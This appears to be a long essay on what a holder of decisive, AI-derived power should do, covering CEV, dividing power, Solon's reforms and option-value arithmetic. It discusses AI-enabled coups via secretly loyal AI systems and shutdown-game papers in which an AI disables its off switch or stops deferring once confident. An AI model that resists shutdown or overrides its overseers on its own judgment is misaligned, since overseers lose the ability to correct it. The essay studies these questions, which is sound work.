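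MacAskill points out that people who doubt that there are moral facts face a version of the same problem, because they can still worry that the future will go against the values they would have after careful reflection. Some of them say that the right answer is whatever they would conclude after that reflection. Carlsmith thinks this constrains the inquiry too little. If someone's reflection led them to settle on making as many bricks as possible, then on this view making bricks would be right. A holder who finds that absurd must have some idea of what good reflection looks like before starting it.

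In 2019, political scientists brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend of debate and gave them briefing papers meant to be fair to both sides. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, especially on immigration. This is mildly encouraging evidence for CEV, which also relies on people learning more and talking to each other. But the participants all lived in one country and were discussing familiar questions, and someone had to choose what to include in the briefing papers.

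### Thinking for ourselves or predicting the answer

CEV would replace a long period of reflection with a prediction of how it would end. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, Anna Salamon asked Wei Dai why he preferred people to do the thinking themselves, and whether that was any safer than programming an AI to work out what they would conclude after long thought. She wondered if the preference was just a bias. She vaguely recalled studies in which people preferred lottery tickets with numbers they had chosen, and felt safer driving than being driven by someone equally good.

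The psychologist Ellen Langer had found something similar in 1975. She had office workers buy one-dollar lottery tickets and later asked what they would sell them for. Those who had picked their own ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and those who were assigned one asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. People may well overvalue their own moral thinking in the same way.

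Dai replied that he wasn't sure Salamon had described the right task. She had asked about extending the preferences people already have. He didn't see why people should extend them at all, and wanted to think first about what they *should* want.

An AI can predict where a line of thought will lead only after somebody has specified which line of thought to predict. If people are unsure what question they are asking, even a perfect prediction may answer the wrong one. In later essays, Dai added that nobody really understands how humans make progress in philosophy, so it would be hard to tell whether a machine was doing philosophy properly.

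But people who think for themselves don't understand the process either. They can notice a problem halfway through and change the question, whereas a prediction might give them only the final answer. But if they spend a century thinking, they may drift into values they would now reject, a risk that a prediction avoids because it changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Someone with decisive power who trusted an AI could ask it for the prediction and treat it only as advice.

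Yudkowsky opposed letting people consult CEV this way. He wanted it to give humanity emergency first aid, and guessed that an AI that argued with people or showed them its reasoning would harm them. He warned that if people came to depend on it for their philosophy, they might one day ask what they would conclude after long thought and find that the only way they knew to answer was to ask the AI.

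## The case for giving the power up or dividing it

Someone with decisive power keeps it while acting, waiting or taking advice, but some readers of the 2008 exchange thought nobody should have it. One of them preferred Yudkowsky to the others seeking this power, but would rather have seen it destroyed or "divided up into smaller bits". This reader doubted that selflessness would lead anyone to build a machine that gave them such power. Another replied that some idealists do die for their ideals, so the world could let a young idealist build the machine while he still meant well, in a way that locked him out of most of the rewards.

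Tolkien's heroes could end the ring's power by destroying it, because its maker had put so much of his strength into it that he could never make another. But if a company deleted its most powerful AI, other companies could still build one, and they would now know it was possible.

Dividing the ring could mean giving twelve people a fragment each, with the ring working only when all twelve are put together, so that any of them can block its use. It could also mean giving each of them a smaller ring, so that any of them can act alone. The United States does some of both. Congress and the president normally have to agree before a bill becomes federal law, while each of the fifty states can pass its own laws on many subjects without asking the others. Fragments would still leave the world with a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though one run by twelve people, while smaller rings would not.

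A commenter called PK proposed something like the smaller rings. Many states would have different constitutions, and people could live in any state that accepted them. Each state would get land and resources in proportion to its population, and a few universal rules, including a right to leave, would override local law. Another reader pointed out that if expulsion were a state's only punishment, somebody could join, cheat and move on. A bigger problem is that someone has to enforce the right to leave against a state that wants to keep its citizens. Anyone strong enough to do that everywhere still has much of the power the holder was trying to get rid of.

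Sharing the power equally among individuals isn't neutral either. Billy Brown, another commenter, argued that giving each person whatever they want would destroy every collectivist or traditional way of life. A later reader answered that people who like such a life could still choose it together. That answer works for a monastery, whose members all decided to join, but less well for a village that wants its children to keep its customs, because the children would have power of their own.

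Wei Dai doubted that a division would last. He argued that competition can turn into a singleton, but that the change can't be reversed because a singleton is stable by definition. Another commenter replied that a singleton could bring back competition if it wanted company. This seems right, but if Dai is right about competition, the holder would also have to leave something in place to stop the pieces from joining up again.

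### One ruler, one failure

In *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, tells a story about a wise king whose neighbours overthrow their own rulers to join his kingdom. Each new province helps the kingdom resist foreign armies but not its own nobles. One noble poisons the king and takes over the enlarged kingdom. Habryka's historical example is Marcus Aurelius, a capable Roman emperor whose son Commodus succeeded him in AD 180 and was more interested in gladiators than in governing.

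Even a holder who is sure of their own goodness has a reason to give up or divide the power, because it will probably outlast them. Habryka thinks that a patchwork of small, badly run groups might achieve much less than one big organisation, but that it wouldn't all fail at once and would leave less for anyone to steal.

Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny within a century. With one world government, there is a 10% chance that everybody ends up under a tyrant and has nowhere to flee. With ten governments of equal size that fail independently, the chance that they all become tyrannies is one in ten billion. On average, a tenth of humanity lives under tyranny in both cases, so division alone doesn't make tyranny rarer. But it nearly always leaves some free countries, which can take in refugees and may help overthrow the tyrants.

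Whether to divide the power depends a great deal on whether one bad government could destroy all the others. With ten governments, as with the ten laboratories, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes wrong. If every tyranny would use a weapon that kills everyone, ten governments are therefore far more dangerous than one.

Habryka accepts that dividing power has drawbacks. Twenty companies sharing a lake may pollute it until the fish die, while a single owner may look after the fish. Similarly, twenty AI companies racing each other could be worse than one with a clear lead. His advice is milder than his title. He says that anyone who plans to concentrate power should first work out how to defend it against corruption and enemies, and that it isn't enough to say the people in charge will be good.

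One reader objected that divided groups are often easier to take over. The Persian Empire paid Greek cities to fight each other, and the conquistadors exploited rivalries in the Americas. A holder of decisive power has no outside enemies to worry about, but could create some by giving the power away.

Division also lets people try different things. The Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese government existed to continue them. Columbus, by contrast, could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. Writers who favour competition between states like this comparison, but Columbus's freedom to keep asking until somebody said yes was a catastrophe for the people of the Caribbean. The unilateralist's curse works in the same way. Trying different things is safest where people can abandon a failed experiment and the experimenters bear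 most of any harm.

### Ruling people who never agreed

The arguments from failure and variety would be much weaker if the holder were certain to rule well forever. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, gives a reason to object even then. He compares a single dominant AI project to the forging of Tolkien's ring, and thinks there is something wrong with gaining enough power to take over the world, whatever one means to do with it. It suddenly deprives everyone else of their say, and even if they are later glad of the results, that doesn't make it legitimate. He sees nothing wrong with persuading people to share one's values, or with getting rich by selling them things they want.

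A large coalition of countries would be better, but he thinks it would still need their citizens' agreement, and there might be no time to get that if AI were advancing very fast. He also points out that a holder of decisive power can ignore everyone's wishes, unlike a company with competitors, which has to pay attention to what its customers want.

Cotton-Barratt connects his worry with the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. A slave whose kind master never gives an order can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. On Pettit's view he isn't free, and neither is anyone who lives under a benevolent holder of decisive power. This also counts against the null action, because a holder who never uses the power could still do so tomorrow, and the domination would end only if the holder lost that ability.

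It is hard to know how much weight to give the objection that everyone else would depend on the power holder's goodwill. Few people would choose to die of a curable disease to avoid that dependence, so the objection is a poor reason to give up the power before using it to cure diseases. It is still a good reason not to keep the power just because things are going well.

Later generations might approve of what a holder of decisive power did, but their approval would not show that the holder had the right to do it. In a second essay, *Democracy is worth it* (2026), Habryka wrote that he was glad Europeans had colonised North America, despite the atrocities, because it led to American democracy. Several readers objected strongly. One imagined that AIs had replaced nearly all human beings and that trillions of them then voted that they were glad of it. The vote would hardly justify the replacement.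 Many of the people harmed by a conquest are not there to vote on it, while many who benefit exist only because it happened. Habryka also made the weaker point that people can sensibly ask which society they would rather live in. That seems right, but the answer doesn't settle whether anyone had the right to impose that society.

### Letting go too fast

A holder who simply gives up the power leaves it for someone else to take. In Hanson's version of the ring story, eleven other people stand around the pedestal, and the worst of them might grab the ring first. The race that the holder won could also start again, this time between people who know it can be won.

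British rule in India ended in a hurry. In February 1947 the British government said it would leave by June 1948, and Lord Mountbatten, the last viceroy, then brought the date forward to August 1947. A lawyer who had never been to India before drew the new border with Pakistan in about five weeks, and the authorities published it two days after independence, so people on both sides had almost no time to prepare. The violence around partition killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million. Historians disagree about whether a slower departure would have saved lives, since Britain was already losing control and Indians had waited a long time for it to go.

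Habryka wrote his second essay, a day after the first, partly to warn against giving up too easily. It discusses President Truman's meeting with Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and was distressed about what he had done. Truman had little patience with him. Habryka has changed his mind several times about who was right, but he sees Truman's point that a president couldn't resign from the problem and that feeling guilty didn't relieve anyone of responsibility. A holder who gives the power away to avoid guilt makes a similar mistake if somebody worse takes it.

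The problem with this objection is that a holder who finds it convincing today will probably still find it convincing next year. Cotton-Barratt notes that, from the holder's point of view, keeping power leaves more options open than sharing it, and there will always be some doubt about who comes next.

### Handing over in stages

A staged transfer is meant to avoid both a scramble for power and a temporary ruler who never leaves. The holder first gives up powers that nobody needs in an emergency, such as control over what people read, but keeps preventing anyone else from seizing decisive power. Courts, elected bodies and inspectors then take over one job at a time, once they have shown that they can do it and stand up to each other. Last, the holder hands the ability to stop a takeover to several bodies that must agree before using it. The council in *So you've taken over the world*, Cotton-Barratt's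 essay on the holder's first year, would be an early step of this kind.

Until the last stage of giving up power, everyone else can rely only on the holder's promise. If a court rules against a holder who still controls every weapon, the ruling takes effect only if the holder chooses to obey it. But if the holder gives up the weapons first, the court may have nobody to enforce its rulings.

The United States ran into this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. Under the plan that its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented to the United Nations, the Americans would give up their bombs after inspection and control were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. Neither side would accept the other's order, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin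 may never have meant to allow inspections, so a better timetable might not have saved the plan. Someone with decisive power could start giving it up without a rival's agreement, but people would have the same reason to doubt that the handover would ever be finished.

Choosing when to give up the power is also difficult. The new institutions may not be ready by a fixed date, but a holder who promises to leave once they are ready can keep finding fault with them. General Zia-ul-Haq seized power in Pakistan in July 1977 and promised elections within 90 days. He postponed them and was still in power when he died in 1988.

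A possible compromise is to set a fixed date for giving up the power, which only an independent body could postpone, by a large majority and for a limited time. The holder would have no vote. A determined holder could still cheat, but the cheating would be obvious, and the people who work for the holder might then refuse to cooperate.

### Solon of Athens

Around 594 BC, Athens was close to civil war. Many poor Athenians had pledged themselves as security for loans, and creditors had sold some of them abroad as slaves. Rich and poor agreed to make Solon, a politician, chief magistrate and mediator, with power to reform the laws. According to *The Constitution of the Athenians*, by Aristotle or one of his pupils, he could have made himself tyrant by joining either side. Plutarch says in his life of Solon that friends urged him to do it, and he told them tyranny was a fine place but had no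 way down.

Solon cancelled debts and banned loans secured on a person's body. He made wealth rather than birth the qualification for high office, and let any citizen bring a case on behalf of someone who had been wronged. Hardly anyone was satisfied, because the rich had lost their loans and the poor had hoped for a share of the land. The Athenians swore to keep his laws, for ten years according to Herodotus and a hundred according to Plutarch. People kept asking Solon to explain or change the laws, so he went abroad for ten years. In Aristotle's account, he thought the Athenians should follow what he had written without him there to interpret it.

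The peace lasted four years. In the fifth, the Athenians quarrelled so badly that they had no chief magistrate, and this happened again a few years later. A magistrate called Damasias then stayed in office for more than two years, until the Athenians removed him by force. In about 561 BC, Peisistratus, a popular general, wounded himself and claimed that his enemies had attacked him. The assembly voted him a bodyguard armed with clubs, and he used it to seize the Acropolis. His opponents drove him out twice, but he came back for good in 546.

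Solon had tried to protect his laws. According to Aristotle's account, he had an old aristocratic council try anyone who plotted against the state, and he made a law that took citizenship away from people who refused to take sides in a civil conflict, though some historians doubt the second. Neither helped when the assembly itself voted for the bodyguard.

We can't conclude from one case that Solon should have stayed. The factions existed before he took office, and Peisistratus seized power more than thirty years after the reforms. If Solon had ruled as a tyrant, Athens would still have had to settle who ruled after he died. Peisistratus ruled fairly mildly by most accounts, but his son Hippias became so harsh that a Spartan army drove him out in 510 BC. Peisistratus had also kept most of Solon's laws, and a few years after Hippias fell, Cleisthenes built a more democratic system partly on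 them. Solon therefore looks more successful if judged by Athens in 500 BC than by Athens in 560.

Solon's case shows that someone can refuse such an opportunity, and that leaving doesn't by itself protect what they leave behind. Even this is somewhat uncertain, because Aristotle's account dates from more than 250 years after the reforms and Plutarch's from about 700, although both quote Solon's own poems. Solon's power also covered only one city, which had armed neighbours, and he had it because both sides had agreed to give it to him.

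Habryka prefers the example of George Washington, who retired after two terms as president and left a system that could defend itself. Washington had advantages that Solon lacked, including a constitution that other people had helped to write and voters who had already taken part in elections under it. Famous successes and failures are also a poor sample, because a fair test would include the rulers who stepped down and are now hardly remembered.

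### Removing the need for helpers

People who seize power have always had to rely on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Even Peisistratus needed men with clubs to take power in Athens. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. If AI systems could do the jobs of soldiers and officials, a very small group might manage without them.

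The report describes three ways this could come about. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to the leader personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve the public, and it might stay hidden until the system was running much of the army. Or a few people at a company or in a government could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

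Davidson and his colleagues want developers to make AI systems refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities among several independent groups. They want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier and advise governments not to centralise AI development in a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. That exception could be large, since anyone who wants a single project will say it is necessary.

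Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, adopted a similar idea in the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Seizures of power have usually needed the help of many people. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained the power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is on a short list of things Claude must never do, however good the argument for it seems.

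The constitution also restricts what Claude may do on its own initiative. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it can object or decline to take part, but it should not deceive people, sabotage the work or escape from human control. If it has strong evidence that somebody has stolen it, it should stop helping and become passive. This is close to the null action, and Yudkowsky's objection applies, because a passive machine may allow a disaster it could have prevented. Anthropic accepts that risk for now because it thinks people can't yet check an AI's values and judgement well enough to trust it with drastic action.

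Anthropic wrote the constitution and trains the model, so someone who gained control of the company could train a new model without the refusal. This limits the constitution as a safeguard against Anthropic itself. It would be much more useful if outsiders could check the training. In *Democracy is worth it*, Habryka says the safeguards at OpenAI failed quickly, despite ambitious bylaws and a board chosen partly for independence. He thinks having part-time board members was a serious mistake. He recommends that members of the trust that oversees Anthropic work full-time and be able to act if they notice something wrong.

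Cotton-Barratt suggests having several leading AI projects, which he calls "Three Rings". They would compete to sell their services, which would make everyone else more capable, and they could punish any of them that behaved badly. He admits that they might collude instead. One reader was more sceptical, and complained that OpenAI had acted against its own charter and no other powerful group had reined it in.

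### Whether some central power is needed

Critics of dividing power think it leaves nobody able to stop the worst dangers. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom imagined that scientists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from materials anyone could buy. Somebody among billions of people would use it, and neither competition nor goodwill would prevent this. He argued that if such a technology can be discovered, civilisation may survive only with very effective policing and some form of world government. The blogger Scott Alexander had also hoped for a single benevolent power, in 2014, because he feared that competition would gradually force everyone to sacrifice whatever they valued to keep up.

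These arguments are conditional, and neither proves that the danger is real, but a holder who gives the power up can't assume that it isn't. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay made the more moderate criticism that power should go to good processes, and that centralisation itself isn't the problem. The difficulty, in this reader's view, is that nobody knows how to build such processes reliably and people don't fully agree on what "good" means. The reader therefore thought that concentrating power in a few hands would probably be very bad, as would an uncontrolled race.

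If some central power is necessary, the holder can still divide it among several bodies. An inspectorate could have the right to enter every large computing centre but not to close any. A court could order a centre to close but have no inspectors or police of its own, and the police could act only on the court's order. The three bodies might still conspire to take over, but far more people would have to keep the secret than if a single holder had all the power.

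## When waiting or deferring is worth its cost

Thinking before acting is worthwhile only if it might change the decision and the delay does less damage than a wrong decision would. Two papers from 1974 showed how to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of choosing wrongly. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered choices such as whether to keep a virgin redwood forest or let a company clear it for timber. People who keep the forest can still clear it next year, but they can't undo the clearing for centuries. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, clearing it now has a hidden downside, because they lose the chance to use what they learn. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently and showed that planners who replace every uncertain benefit with its average will choose irreversible projects too often.

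The planners lose option value, the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. Someone with decisive power has more option value to lose than a forestry department, but the calculation is the same.

### A permanent act with a 60% chance of being right

Suppose a holder is considering a world constitution that nobody can ever amend. There is a 60% chance that this is right and the world gains 100 units of value, and a 40% chance that it is wrong and the world loses 100. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Never acting has a value of 0, so a holder who compares only these two options will act.

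If the holder could wait and find out for certain whether the constitution would turn out well, they would adopt it only if it would. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, minus any loss from the delay, so it is better than acting now as long as that loss is less than 40. This depends on the constitution being permanent. If the holder could repeal it without loss as soon as it went wrong, acting now would also be worth nearly 60, and the benefits would come sooner.

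Evidence is rarely certain, so suppose that waiting brings a signal that is right 80% of the time, such as the result of a trial in one country. In 48% of cases the constitution is good and the trial goes well, and in 8% it is bad but the trial still goes well. A holder who acts only after a good trial can expect 48 − 8 = 40, before subtracting any losses from delay. This is 20 more than acting now, so waiting is better if those losses are below 20.

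A signal that is right only 60% of the time adds nothing. A good trial would now be worth 36 − 16 = 20, the same as the holder could get without waiting. After a bad trial, the constitution would be equally likely to be good or bad, so the holder would have no reason to prefer either choice.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, a signal is useful only if it is more reliable than the holder's existing opinion. A holder who is 99% sure that a malaria drug is safe gains nothing by consulting an adviser who is right 80% of the time, because they should hand out the drug whatever the adviser says. Even perfect information would raise the expected value of acting only from 98% to 99% of the possible gain. This supports the division of tasks in Cotton-Barratt's timetable, which puts cures in the first week and leaves the lasting questions open.

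This changes when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose an act has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. Acting now is worth 90 − 100 = −10, so the holder shouldn't do it, even though it would probably turn out well. Waiting for the 80% signal is worth 72 − 20 = 52. An adviser less reliable than the holder's own opinion can be very valuable if the rare mistake is bad enough. Most proposals to settle the world's future permanently are probably more like this example than like the malaria drug.

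### Losing the holder before the answer comes

So far we have assumed that the holder will still be alive, in power and well-meaning when the signal arrives. Let *d* be the chance that at least one of these is false, and suppose that the plan then achieves nothing. Waiting for the 80% signal is then worth (1 − *d*) × 40, minus whatever is lost through delay. At *d* = 0.5 this is at most 20, so waiting is no better than acting now even if nothing is lost through delay. If delay loses 10, waiting stops being worthwhile at *d* = 0.25.

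A holder who becomes corrupt is worse than one who dies, because they keep the power and may use it. If corruption does as much damage as a bad constitution, waiting is worth (1 − *d*) × 40 − *d* × 100, where *d* is the chance of corruption during the wait. Waiting then breaks even with acting now at *d* = 1/7, or about 14%. A 2% chance of corruption each year would reach that level in less than eight years. Whether 2% is realistic depends on how power affects people's judgement.

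The risk of corruption favours early acts that take power away from the holder much more than early acts in general, because acting early helps only if it ends the danger. A holder who announces a constitution but keeps all their power can become corrupt the following year and ignore it. The risk is also a reason to make the decision depend less on one person. If a council has already agreed to take over when the holder falls ill, as in Cotton-Barratt's plan, a stroke no longer destroys the value of waiting.

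### The off-switch game

A holder of decisive power who defers to someone better informed faces nearly the same calculation as one who waits for a trial. The other person's decision takes the place of the trial's result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this reasoning to explain why a machine might let people switch it off.

In the off-switch game, a robot's only goal is to do what is best for a human, but the robot is unsure what that is. It can carry out an act at once, which amounts to disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the human knows what the act is worth and chooses sensibly, the robot never does worse by waiting, because the human will allow the act if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

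Let *U* be what the act is worth to the human. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with the better of its other two options, is the smaller of two amounts:

- E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), the good that the act would do in the cases where it is good
- E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0), the harm that the act would do in the cases where it is bad

For an act with the same odds as the constitution, these are 60 and 40, so deferring gains 40, the difference between the value of deciding with certain knowledge (60) and the value of acting now (20).

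For waiting to help, the human's choice has to depend on what the act is worth. If the robot expected the switch to go off at random, waiting would never beat its best alternative, because a random shutdown would stop good acts as often as bad ones.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

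If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is already 90% sure that Alice would want the room. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask unless doing so would inconvenience Alice by more than half a unit. An overconfident holder of power will likewise see little benefit in consulting anybody.

### When the other person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler understands very little about driving. Deferring is worthwhile only when the machine's uncertainty is large compared with the human's unreliability.

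In the constitution example, deferring to someone who is right 80% of the time is worth 40. Deferring to someone who is right 60% of the time is worth 20, the same as acting alone. If the person is right only 55% of the time, deferring is worth 15, so the machine would do better to act alone.

The general result assumes that the robot's estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π be the chance that the human allows the act, which rises as the act gets better, and let π′ be how steeply it rises. The gain from deferring is then

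σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's choices follow the act's real value closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine less confident than the evidence justifies, in the hope of making it safe, strengthens its incentive to defer but also makes it less useful. The loss is larger when the machine has more acts to choose from. A holder who tried to stay humble by pretending to know nothing would have the same problem, because they would have to ask permission even to cure malaria.

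A machine that is certain of its goal has no reason to let a fallible human switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches this conclusion for several models of imperfect human judgement. In the game, the human sends the machine information about their preferences, and the machine uses it to estimate what they value. The machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those values, but uncertainty isn't sufficient, as the toddler example shows.

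### Advice and obedience

The mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information can never make a decision worse on average, provided the person maximises expected value and is sure to update their beliefs correctly. For example, a 55% signal won't help the holder, but they can ignore it and still get 20.

Someone who has handed the decision over can't ignore the answer, so they get 15. Neth makes this point about Rob, who might mishear Alice's "yes" as "no". When Rob is already 90% sure that she wants the hotel, asking gains only half a unit, and a mishearing rate of just over 1% cancels that gain. In this simple model, taking advice is never worse than obeying it. Obeying becomes better when the holder can't be trusted to weigh the advice properly, for instance because they have started to think anyone who disagrees with them is a fool.

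Neth also doubts that machines will always seek free information. Some theories of rational choice let a person give extra weight to the worst outcome, and such a person may refuse evidence because it could mislead them. Good's theorem also fails for anyone who thinks they might respond to evidence incorrectly. Correct updating takes so much computation that even a powerful machine would probably have to approximate it, and a sensible machine would take that into account. Similarly, a holder of decisive power who expects to be swayed by flattering reports may be right not to read them.

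### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters about the act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the machine each know only part of this.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI assistant has some code and knows whether it is the old kind, which suits version 1.0, or the new kind, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code gains 5 on version 2.0 but loses 5 on version 1.0, which it crashes.

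If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, because the possible crash outweighs the possible success, and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant has the same goal as the human and disobeys nobody, but the best policy has it bypass the off switch half the time.

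Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer without loss if the human has all the machine's information, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the human's. When each has information the other lacks, giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. Letting them communicate a little can have the same effect. But if either can share everything with the other, the other can safely make the whole decision.

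The last result is the useful one for someone with decisive power. A council that sees only what the holder chooses to show it will approve bad plans and block good ones, giving the holder a legitimate reason to bypass it. A holder who wants the council to decide should first give it full access to their information. The proofs assume that both sides want the same thing, that asking has no downside and that there is only one decision to make. All three assumptions would probably be false for a real holder and council.

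### A machine that has learned enough

The machine defers because it is uncertain about what people value, but it can reduce that uncertainty by watching them. Once it has learned all it can from their behaviour, their decisions give it no new information, and it has no further reason to let them decide. This is called the problem of fully updated deference.

A machine may have a reason to avoid being switched off long before it understands human values well. If it expects to understand them in a year, it may conclude that everybody would be better off if it were still running then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in 2016. In their model, the robot could learn what the human wanted only from the human's decision about whether to switch it off. They noted that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed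 from those sources and then decide for itself.

If the machine has learned the right values, this does no harm. When the stakes are even, a machine that correctly assigns a 95% probability to an act being good should overrule a human who is right 80% of the time. But its designers may have given it the wrong model of how human behaviour reveals human values. It would then become very confident about the wrong goal, and seeing people rush to the off switch wouldn't lower its confidence, because its model would already explain their behaviour.

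Defenders of the approach reply that the fault then lies in the learning method, not in uncertainty itself. That is correct, but people wanted an off switch because they expected the learning method to have faults. Deference that works only when the machine has been taught correctly can't protect anyone from those faults.

Recent papers look for other reasons to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the game, so that the machine can leave the decision to the human, block the shutdown or cause it. A good design would neither block nor cause a shutdown, and would still work properly when left running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that a machine which cares about human preferences changes its beliefs when asked to shut down, and probably also cares whether it dodges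 the request. Disobedience would then count as bad in itself, whatever the machine had learned.

Making a machine treat disobedience as a loss would help only up to a point. If the loss is 50, the machine will obey when it thinks its plan is worth 20 and disobey when it thinks the plan is worth 90. Similarly, a person with decisive power who has listened to the same advisers for ten years may decide that they already know what the advisers will say and don't need to ask. A promise not to act without the council's consent would protect against this better than a habit of consulting it, because the promise doesn't depend on the person still being unsure.

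### How many people die during a delay

When Hanson advised against sudden moves, a commenter, James Miller, objected, "But about 100 people die every minute!" That figure was about right in 2008. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives a current figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is 118 a minute or about 62 million a year.

Douglas Reay's later estimate of six million deaths in three weeks was too high, and the real number is about 3.6 million. Reay divided the world's population by an average lifespan of 70 years, which works only if the population has stopped growing. A population that has been growing has more young people than old ones, so fewer die each year. TheOtherDave's argument still holds after the correction, in a weaker form. If each death during a delay loses an expected 500 years of life, waiting three weeks means a loss of about 11 weeks per living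 person, not 21.

These totals apply only to delaying something that would prevent every death, which few acts would do. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so eliminating it a day later means about 1,600 more deaths. Waiting another day to decide who owns the other galaxies harms no one now alive. A holder who cites the 170,000 deaths to justify a quick decision about the constitution is counting deaths that the constitution wouldn't prevent.

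Even if the constitution somehow brought a cure for ageing and disease, a fairly long wait would still be better on these figures. About 0.75% of the people alive today will die in the next year, so waiting a year for the 80% signal would reduce its value to them from 40 to 39.7. Waiting ten years would reduce it to about 37, still far better than the 20 from acting now. Millions of people would die in those ten years, but a 40% chance of permanently harming everyone is worse. Waiting would cut that chance to 8%.

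### Counting everyone who might ever live

Uni, the reader who suggested freezing the world, told Miller that a hundred people were practically nothing compared with all the future people at stake. Bostrom made a careful version of this argument in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He supposed that ten billion people could live around an average star, and that our supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars. Roughly a hundred trillion potential lives would then be lost for every second we delay settling them.

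Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than haste. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time. Someone who counts potential people as much as existing ones should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to achieve that reduction.

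As TheOtherDave told Reay, this kind of reasoning counts equally against waiting if the delay itself adds to the risk. Bostrom's argument also depends on the controversial view that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. In the same paper, he accepted that speed matters much more to people who care only about those who already exist.

### Counting only people alive now

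Bostrom returned to that second view in a 2026 paper about when to launch superintelligent AI, which deliberately leaves out future generations. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that worked as hoped would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

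This compares launching now with never launching, as the holder did at first with the constitution. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall over time as people work on safety. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the answer is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, it would take 9.4 years to get there.

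If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice in the model is to launch at a 69% risk of killing everyone. Waiting longer would reduce the risk so slowly that most of the people waiting would die before it made much difference. The wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small.

The later versions change how much future years are worth. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are for the case where the risk falls by 10% a year.

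| How the model values future life | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
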